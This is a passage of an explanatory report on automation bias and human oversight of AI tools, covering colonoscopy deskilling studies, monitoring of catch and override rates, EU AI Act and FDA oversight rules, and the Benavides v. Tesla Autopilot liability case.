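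The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so other changes at the same time may have affected the results. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high partly by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

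Another result in the study makes it less convincing that doctors simply lost unaided skill. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before they had it. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. A change in patients or a faster pace could explain the lower-than-expected detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, and that this may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier trials.

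The harm to patients is also unclear. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the change as before it, although these were rare.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

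| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was the increase among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall from 28% to about 23% is within that range, but a fall as large as the one in Poland, where the ratio was 0.69, is just outside it. The less experienced doctors had over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

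The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors probably still knew how to recognise an adenoma but may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark one. The two studies also counted different things, and a loss confined to very small growths would not appear in the Norwegian figures. A hospital whose AI sometimes fails, or is available in only some rooms, is in the Polish doctors' position and should plan for a drop in detection when doctors work without it.

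Longer use can make people forget skills they once had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. People may also fail to learn a skill at all. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, software engineers who did a coding task with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, while those who worked without one scored 67%.

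### Practising without the tool

An organisation doesn't need to preserve every skill that staff lose when a tool takes over a task. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and that this frees attention for other work. They consider it unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is missing, degraded or misleading. An organisation should therefore first list what staff would have to do during an outage and what they need to know to spot the tool's mistakes.

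For those skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and recording performance with and without it separately. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Evidence from aviation gives some support for regular practice, but little guidance on how much people need. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. In airport security, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies that found recurrent computer-based training necessary to keep detection high. International rules now require such training. Hospitals could similarly require regular sessions on cases with known answers.

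Practising without the tool on real patients may deprive them of its help. Less experienced doctors most need the practice, but on the Norwegian figures they would find a polyp in about 8 fewer of every 100 patients on a day without AI, while experienced doctors would find about as many as usual. Trainees can instead practise on recorded examinations, or read a scan without the AI and then look again with it on.

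Recorded cases are also better for measuring skill. To notice a fall in detection from 28% to 22% in ordinary work, a hospital would need about 816 examinations before and another 816 after, more than the Polish study had from all 19 doctors. Half the cases in a recorded set can contain a growth, so the hospital would need far fewer examinations.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure of change in unaided skill:

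drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests.

A fall from 78% in January to 72% in July is a drift of −1 point a month. The measure has been tried only in a simulation, but all it requires is a repeated test of equal difficulty. If people still do well on the test but poorly on days when the tool is off, they have kept the skill but are paying less attention, so more lessons in recognising adenomas would not help them much.

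### Reading the logs

For each output, the organisation should keep:

- the case, the tool's version, its output and any confidence score;
- when the output appeared, when the user decided and which pieces of evidence they opened;
- the user's first judgement, if the interface asks for one, their final decision and their reason for any override;
- how many cases the user had already handled that shift, and how many were waiting;
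- whether the case was seeded, and the correct answer once somebody knows it.

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to calculate from these logs and the easiest to misread. In the earlier symbols, it is (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) + *p*(1 − *k*). Throughout the table, users override 1% of right outputs.

| Situation (invented) | All outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
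| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool wrong in 3% of cases, users catch 60% of errors | 97.2% | 99% | 40% |
| Same tool, users catch 10% of errors | 98.7% | 99% | 90% |
| Better tool, wrong in 1% of cases, users catch 60% of errors | 98.4% | 99% | 40% |

A manager who saw acceptance rise from 97.2% to about 98.5% could not tell whether the tool had improved or people had almost stopped checking. The share of wrong outputs that people accept distinguishes the two, and the organisation can estimate it from seeded cases and rechecked outputs.

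Time per decision helps show when reviewers could not have checked the tool's output. If a summary takes at least two minutes to read and a third of acceptances come within one minute, the reviewers cannot have read the full summary in those cases. The share of decisions made below the minimum time is more useful than the average time, which a few cases left open during a break can inflate. The minimum depends on the job, since baggage screeners can properly decide within seconds. A slow decision does not prove careful checking. In Taib's study, mammogram readers looked at the cancers they missed for about as long with AI as without it, but they missed more cancers with AI.

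Someone other than the user needs to check whether overrides were justified. A specialist can review a random sample each month and record how many were. If most were unjustified, users distrust the tool too much or do not understand its output. If most were justified and the number of overrides is growing, the tool is probably getting worse or receiving cases it was not built for.

After an update, users may override the tool less often because the new version makes fewer mistakes, or because it makes new ones they have not learned to recognise. The organisation can check which by testing users with two sets of seeded errors. One set stays the same across versions, so a change in results suggests a change in the users. The other comes from the new version's own mistakes. If people still catch 60% of the old errors but only 20% of the new ones, they are checking as well as before but need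 help recognising the new kind.

### When to retrain, redesign or withdraw

An organisation should decide before release what results would make it act, and who has the authority to switch the tool off. If it can tolerate at most *U* uncaught errors per output, users have to catch at least

*k* = 1 − *U* ÷ *p*

of the tool's errors. With a limit of 15 uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs, they have to catch half of them when the tool is wrong in 3% of cases. If the error rate rises to 4%, they have to catch 62.5%, so a catch rate that was acceptable last year may no longer be enough. More harmful errors need a lower limit.

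When the catch rate falls below this minimum, the logs can help identify the cause. If people had more cases than they could check, the first step is to cut the caseload. Retraining makes sense when a few people do much worse than their colleagues over many seeded cases, or when everyone misses an unfamiliar kind of error that they could learn to spot. If most of a trained team misses errors at a reasonable caseload, the organisation should change the interface or stop showing advice on the cases where people miss the most errors. After a bad update, the organisation can return to the previous version while it investigates.

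The organisation should withdraw the tool if staff make more harmful errors with it than they would without it and the problem can't be fixed quickly. If a dangerous error keeps getting past reviewers, the organisation should suspend the tool without waiting for the monthly count. Either step requires enough people who can still do the work unaided. The hospital with 480 summaries a day should therefore know how many its doctors could write themselves, and which patients' summaries they would write first.

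## What regulators require of makers and deployers

Most of this monitoring is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. In the United States, some clinical software is not regulated as a medical device because clinicians can check its advice. The value of both sets of rules depends on how well people check the software's output.

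### When the EU duties begin

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

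| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties begin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the laws in Annex I | Medical software that needs approval from an outside body | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Either kind | Only after a significant change in design |
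| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | Either kind | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A provider that sells the first copy of a diagnostic tool in July 2028 can keep selling the same design to private clinics without meeting the new duties. The exemption ends only if the design changes significantly. It continues even if the share of the tool's errors that users catch falls from 60% to 10%, because the design is still the same.

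The European Parliament wanted to move medical devices and several other products out of the main high-risk regime. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the national governments, objected that this would largely exempt those products from the high-risk rules. Medical devices stayed in, but the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply because product law already protects people equally well. Makers of clinical tools therefore can't yet be sure which parts of the oversight rules they will have to follow. The Commission can't use this power to limit Article 26, which covers hospitals and other deployers.

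Many analytic tools fall outside the high-risk categories altogether. A language model that helps a consultancy draft a policy report is probably not high-risk, and the Act exempts systems used only for national security. (Cars mostly follow the vehicle rules described earlier.)

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers of nearly all AI systems to support their staff's "AI literacy", although the Omnibus made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level. General knowledge of AI is weak protection against its errors. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

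### What the provider has to do

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and estimate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures to reduce them. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such misuse includes unintended uses that may result from foreseeable human behaviour.

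If a manual tells clinicians to verify every output, accepting outputs without checking them is contrary to the intended use, but after decades of experiments it is hard to call unforeseeable. On this reading, the provider must still include complacency in its risk assessment. Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible before relying on warnings. That order fits the evidence, because putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not significantly help Skitka's students.

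Article 9 does not specify how to estimate the risk of complacency, so one provider may test its users with seeded errors and count how many they miss, while another may only record automation bias as "medium" in a spreadsheet.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

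- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Being able to override a system helps little if the user sees no reason to do so. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator were free to ignore the false fire warning. Specific training to make users aware of automation bias is more promising, although such training reduced only commission errors among Skitka's students.

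Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Both could compare the same blurry image with the same photograph, so the second check may add little. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams goes further by requiring independent evidence before a lineup. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing and border control where it considers the rule disproportionate, although a false match by the police can lead to an innocent person being jailed.

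### What the deployer has to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk even when people follow the instructions;
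- keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.

Article 26 sets no limit on caseloads. The four reviewers in the discharge-summary example have less than half the time a proper check takes, but they could all be competent, trained and free to override the tool. The hospital would then be breaking the law only if "support" includes enough time. It should, since nobody can oversee a tool effectively without time to read its output, but the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

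The duty to suspend also has a gap, because it applies when the system may be dangerous in use "in accordance with the instructions". If the instructions tell staff to check everything and they check almost nothing, the hospital can argue that the instructions are sound and the duty does not apply. The hospital would still have to explain how it ensured that staff followed the instructions.

Six months of logs don't go back far enough to compare this January's catch rate with last January's. The automatic logs may also omit the details that matter most for judging a reviewer's check, such as which evidence the reviewer opened.

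Many teams point to an organisational chart when asked to prove that they have assigned oversight properly, according to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. The chart shows who is responsible but not whether that person catches errors.

### Enforcing awareness of a bias

The Act assigns the duty on automation bias to the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes. This mismatch is central to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases reviewers get, how they are trained and whether they are held accountable for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. Their reading is plausible, but it does not bind courts, and Article 26 does not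 mention automation bias.

They also expect some providers to read the duty as requiring only notification and to put a paragraph about bias in the manual. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, which a notice does not achieve if it changes nobody's behaviour.

Proving a breach is harder. A single wrong decision is weak evidence, since even a careful reviewer misses some errors. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts who examine the training material, the logs and the time spent on each decision.

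Sometimes there is no agreed right answer either. In one of their examples, a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer may still judge the selection fair.

Proof takes less effort than Laux and Ruschemeier suggest when an organisation seeds errors in its routine work. The hospital in the discharge-summary example could detect a large fall in its catch rate with about four hours of extra reviewing a month. An inspector with the results would not need to prove why reviewers missed errors. If they miss most errors that a careful person could find, the oversight is ineffective, whether the cause is bias, haste or lack of skill. Seeding can't settle the hiring case, because nobody can insert an error where people disagree about the right answer.

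A duty that covers only over-reliance could also lead providers to encourage too little reliance. A provider could reduce its legal risk by casting doubt on every output, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that wrongful overrides would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. Regulators should therefore consider the override rate alongside the catch rate.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They write that testing every oversight arrangement would be ideal, but they doubt that the standards bodies will impose that cost on all high-risk systems. As a fallback, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

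They also criticise an exemption in Article 6. A provider can decide, without prior approval from any authority, that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The duty to counter automation bias covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to an exempted system, even though a reviewer may still defer to it.

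Data protection law fills part of the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a bank's loan decision depends decisively on it, even though the bank formally makes the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. A bank whose staff approve nearly every recommendation may therefore get little legal protection from their approval.

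### A US exemption for advice that clinicians can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Software that meets all four of the law's criteria can be sold without FDA review.

The first criterion rules out software that analyses medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so tools that read mammograms remain devices. The software must also work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth criterion, under which the maker must intend the software to let the professional independently review the basis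 for its recommendations, and must not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The FDA issued non-binding guidance on how it now interprets these criteria on 6 January 2026, replacing its September 2022 version. It reissued the guidance on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

Lawyers give conflicting accounts of how the FDA treats automation bias and urgent decisions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of both, which had affected whether software counted as support for a professional. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that software for time-critical decisions is still a device, and that the FDA still warns of automation bias, especially when time is short.

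According to a comparison in the National Law Review, the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance indicated that software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion, on support for professionals. The FDA has since deleted most of that language but left at least one statement to the same effect. It also added a passage under the fourth criterion, on independent review, saying it will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Makers should therefore not assume that an alert demanding action within minutes is exempt.

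Moving the concern about urgency to the fourth criterion makes sense, because urgency is dangerous mainly when it leaves no time to check. The FDA has also become more willing to exempt software that gives a single recommendation, as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes. A list of options is not clearly safer. In the 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues on complex sepsis cases, physicians who saw a single recommendation made optimal choices 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw two or three options.

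The larger problem is that, under the fourth criterion, a tool can be exempt from device regulation because clinicians are able to check its recommendations, whether or not they do. Suppose an exempt tool explains every recommendation and is wrong in 3% of 1,000 cases. If clinicians read the explanation one time in five, and spot 80% of the errors when they do, they miss about 25 of the 30 errors. A second tool is wrong in only 1% of the same cases but can't explain its recommendations, so it is still regulated as a device. Even if clinicians catch none of its errors, they miss only 10.

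The criterion still does some good, because it rewards makers for showing clinicians evidence they can check quickly. The FDA may also have little room to ask for more. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions the statute did not support. They could say the same of a requirement for catch rates, which might therefore need a new law.

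### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules relying on a human check may fail to prevent harm and can also make faulty tools acceptable. He examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

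Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. In Green's view, putting a person formally in charge still lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify, and lets the agency and the vendor blame that person when the tool goes wrong.

A rule that requires only a human reviewer can permit a tool that makes decisions worse. Suppose that benefits officers get 12% of cases wrong on their own, and an agency wants to use a tool that gets 20% wrong. The tool is too inaccurate to decide alone, so the agency promises that an officer will review each result. If officers catch 30% of the tool's errors and never override a right answer, 14% of decisions will be wrong. They would have to catch more than 40% of its errors to bring the rate below 12%.

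Oversight still catches some errors. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who could open the evidence beside each claim declined to use 64% of the AI's wrong verdicts. The reviewers of default judgments did better with their tool than without it, although they accepted some of its mistakes. Green wrote before most of these experiments and was discussing government algorithms, such as risk scores for criminal defendants. In later studies, catch rates varied widely with the tool, the user and the interface, so "people cannot oversee algorithms" is too strong as a general rule.

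Green would keep the human reviewer but require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Defenders of oversight rules can reply that regulators could demand such evidence under existing law. The EU AI Act gives regulators some basis for doing so with high-risk systems, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Under the Act, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, and an authority might not look at the evidence until after a complaint or an accident. Green's approach would stop the benefits tool before it decided any cases.

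His objection is therefore strongest against rules that require only that a person be present, and much weaker where an organisation has to show how many errors that person catches.

### Evidence of compliance in substance

An inspector, a buyer or a hospital board could ask for the items below. "Yes" means the AI Act requires the item for high-risk systems once the duties take effect, and "arguably" means it may, depending on how courts interpret a broader duty. US device law requires none of these items for software it excludes, although that software must let professionals review the basis of its advice. Meeting these duties does not determine who pays for an injury, which in the EU depends partly on the separate Product Liability Directive.

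The catch rate and the override rate deserve attention first, because without them nobody can tell whether the other measures work.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | Does the AI Act require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A risk assessment that covers users who stop checking | Provider | Arguably: Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse but does not name complacency |
| An estimate of uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs | Provider | No |
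| An interface that lets users interpret, override and stop the system | Provider | Yes (Article 14) |
| Measures that enable users to remain aware of automation bias | Provider | Yes (Article 14) |
| A seeded-error test with the intended users and an unaided group | Provider | Arguably: Article 14 requires effective oversight but no particular test |
| Records of who oversees the tool, their training and their authority | Deployer | Arguably: Article 26 requires suitable overseers but does not specify these records |
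| A calculation showing that reviewers have time to check | Deployer | Arguably: Article 26 requires "necessary support" |
| The system's automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Deployer | Yes, for logs under its control (Article 26) |
| Records of the evidence users opened and their reasons for overrides | Deployer | No |
| Catch and override rates from live work | Deployer | No: Article 26 requires monitoring but not these figures |
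| A limit on uncaught errors above which the deployer withdraws the tool | Deployer | No: Article 26 requires suspension in some cases but no limit set in advance |
| A tested plan for working without the tool | Deployer | No |

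## Deciding whether the maker is liable

A maker that follows every oversight rule may still have to compensate people its product injures. When a user's inattention contributed to the injury, American courts typically ask five questions: whether the maker should have foreseen the lapse, whether the design was defective, whether a warning would have been enough, whether the defect contributed to the injury, and how to divide fault. *Benavides v. Tesla* raised all five. It produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

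### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee used Autopilot for most of his 100-mile commute between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys. On the night of 25 April 2019, he was on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road where Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour. He pressed the accelerator to go 62, which overrode the speed control, but the car kept steering itself. A little over a minute before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up.

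The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alert.

McGee told the police that he had looked down. He later testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely but also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. People can hold both beliefs at once, as Skitka's students did when they doubted their aid but let it monitor the gauges.

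Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, which asked the court to decide the case without a trial. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on that request in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). At this stage a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, so Bloom did not decide that Autopilot was defective.

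### Whether the maker should have foreseen the lapse

Tesla argued that McGee's carelessness was the only cause of the crash. The plaintiffs replied that makers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that a user's mistake frees the maker from liability only if it is highly unusual or bizarre.

Reaching for a phone is neither. The NTSB had already linked Joshua Brown's death in 2016 to overreliance on Autopilot. Tesla also had evidence about McGee himself, because his car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he owned it. A strikeout came after three warnings about inattention and switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive. But McGee often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again, on average within two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

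Makers of AI tools may hold similar records of their own users, and a record of misuse can become evidence that the maker knew about it. Keeping fewer logs to avoid this would be a poor defence, because a court can also ask what the maker should have known.

Even if a company foresaw a lapse, the plaintiff has to show that something was wrong with the design. Florida courts do not expect makers to insure against every foreseeable accident or to sell the safest product possible.

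### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. States differ on which test they use. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2015 that a plaintiff can win under the consumer-expectation test without proposing an alternative design.

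The plaintiffs' experts, the engineer Alan Moore and the automation researcher Mary Cummings, described three defects. Marquette University Law School's analysis *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, written as the trial began, names only the first two, but Bloom also allowed the third.

**Use outside the design domain.** Like Brown, McGee was using Autopilot on a type of road that the manual advised against, although the car could detect the road type. Autopilot already would not run with a door open or a seat belt unfastened. General Motors confined its system to suitable roads. Tesla replied that industry guidance leaves the choice of road to the driver, and that General Motors had to be stricter because its system was hands-free. Bloom held that following industry standards is evidence of a sound design but does not prove it.

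Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel, through steering torque, during the last 20 seconds, so a quicker hands-off alert would have made no difference. Bloom answered that this was the problem Cummings had described. McGee could hold the wheel while looking at the floor, and a camera pointed at his face would have been more likely to detect that.

**The car did not alert the driver or brake after it detected obstacles.** Tesla said it had designed the alert and braking functions for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have reliably avoided the side of a parked vehicle at night at the speed of the crash. Its expert had run tests to support this. Judge Bloom allowed the night-time tests as evidence but excluded a daytime test at 25 miles an hour because it was too unlike the crash.

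Tesla's reply to the third theory would be strong under the risk-utility test, because a plaintiff cannot easily call an alternative design reasonable if nobody could build it. The reply matters less under the consumer-expectation test. If ordinary buyers expected the car to brake or sound an alert for an obstacle, the plaintiffs did not have to find another car that would have done so.

Advertising partly shapes what buyers expect. A Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Cummings also cited a survey in which 47 of 675 German drivers thought that Autopilot meant the car could drive itself. That is 7%, so the survey is weak evidence about the ordinary consumer. However, someone who knows that a car needs a driver may still expect it to brake for a parked truck.

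The consumer-expectation test doesn't suit complacency well. People expect more of a system the longer it works well, so a maker could face more liability as its product improves. A maker could also reduce its liability by advertising modestly, without changing a dangerous design. The risk-utility test focuses on what the maker could have built instead, which a designer also needs to know.

### What a safer design may cost

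The American judge Learned Hand wrote the best-known version of this comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a camera-based driver monitor costs $100 per car and removes a 1 in 50,000 chance, over the life of the car, of a crash that does $10 million of harm. The expected saving is $10 million ÷ 50,000 = $200 per car, twice the monitor's cost, so omitting the monitor is negligent. In a million cars, the monitors would cost $100 million and prevent 20 crashes that would have done a total of $200 million of harm.

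*P* has to be the risk that the precaution removes, which may be much less than the total risk. If inattention causes such a crash in 1 car in 50,000 but the camera would prevent only 40% of these crashes, the expected saving per car falls from $200 to $80, which is less than the camera's $100 price. The burden includes more than the price of the part. If false alarms annoyed each owner as much as losing $120, the total burden would be $220, and even a camera that prevented all of these crashes would not be worth fitting.

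The formula does not determine which of two parties should take a precaution when either could. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the party who could have avoided it most cheaply, who is now often called the least-cost avoider. Tesla could argue that this was McGee. Nobody disputed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds, and looking up would have cost him nothing.

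But the comparison changes over the years that somebody owns a car. Suppose that an owner supervises the automation for 3,000 hours and would pay 10 cents an hour to avoid the effort of constant attention. That effort costs $300, three times as much as the camera, and it will still fail sometimes because people can't stay alert just by deciding to. The camera prevents a crash by getting the driver to look up, so the camera and the driver aren't really alternatives.

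### When a warning is not enough

Makers have often argued that they warned the user, and American law long favored this defense. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law. Under it, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, so a product that was safe when they did so was not defective.

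The third Restatement, published in 1998, reversed the priority. A maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The commentary gives users' inattention as one reason. Where no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is usually enough. Restatements do not bind courts, and Florida still follows the second Restatement on some points, including the consumer-expectation test.

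Howard Latin, a law professor, had made the case for this change in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). He argued that even a clear and accurate warning does not protect people from predictable inattention. People use far too many products to read, understand and remember every warning. Even someone who has understood a danger can forget it when tired, hurried or distracted. Since makers can predict such lapses and a warning does not prevent them, Latin wanted makers to be liable when a feasible design would have prevented the injury.

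Defenders of warnings reply that they are cheap and leave people free to accept a risk. Designing for the least attentive user can also make a product more expensive or less useful for everyone else. This argument is fair for a sharp kitchen knife, whose owner bears most of the risk, but weaker for a car, because Benavides and Angulo had not accepted any risk. The experiments described earlier mostly support Latin's view when the warning is permanent and general. An alert that sounds when a driver looks away is different, and lawyers may call it a warning while engineers call it part of the design.

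The plaintiffs brought a separate claim that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that a jury might find this danger was not obvious, given Tesla's public statements about Autopilot's safety.

She then considered the messages on the display, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. She classed these as instructions because they did not mention that ignoring them could lead to injury or death. The manual repeatedly mentioned this risk, but McGee had never opened it. In Florida, failing to read a warning usually defeats a claim that it was badly worded, unless the maker's choices kept the user from reading it. Cummings testified that the manual was hard to get at on the car's touchscreen,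 and Bloom left the matter to the jury.

McGee also testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual. This weakens the warning claim, because it suggests that an easier-to-find manual would not have saved anyone. It also illustrates Latin's argument unusually well.

### Whether the defect contributed

In Florida, the plaintiff has to show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury. The defect does not have to be the only or main cause, so McGee's admission of responsibility did not end the case against Tesla.

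Tesla had a serious argument here, because Moore and Cummings both conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers run the stop sign at that junction while driving without Autopilot. Bloom held that the experts did not have to rule out this possibility and could reason that a man steering for himself on a dark road would probably have paid more attention.

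Moore's most specific proposal was to suspend Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. Tesla objected that this would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether McGee would have had Autopilot that night. Bloom noted that McGee would either have driven more carefully to avoid suspension, or carried on as before and been much more likely to have Autopilot suspended that night. The second half of this argument is convincing, because he had struck out earlier on that drive. The first half is less certain, and Moore's support for it included informal conversations with Tesla owners. Tesla has since adopted a one-week suspension, which makes it hard for the company to argue that suspensions do nothing.

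The distances give some support to the third theory. The car detected the stop sign from 61 metres away, and in the reconstruction Tesla's expert used, the Tahoe stood about 42 metres beyond the sign. At 62 miles an hour, an alert at that moment would have given McGee about 3.7 seconds. If he had taken two seconds to sit up, look and brake hard, he would have had about 48 metres left, which is roughly what a car needs to stop from that speed on a dry road. However, a car can detect a stop sign without detecting that it is about to hit something.

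Bloom dismissed two other claims. The plaintiffs had no evidence of a manufacturing defect, which would require McGee's car to differ from Tesla's intended design. They suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but did not persuade her. Their claim of negligent misrepresentation failed because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and if anyone had relied on Tesla's statements, it was McGee.

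### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla had to pay compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury awarded Benavides's parents $59 million. Since 33% of that is about $19.5 million, the $43 million usually reported as compensation appears to be Tesla's share of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

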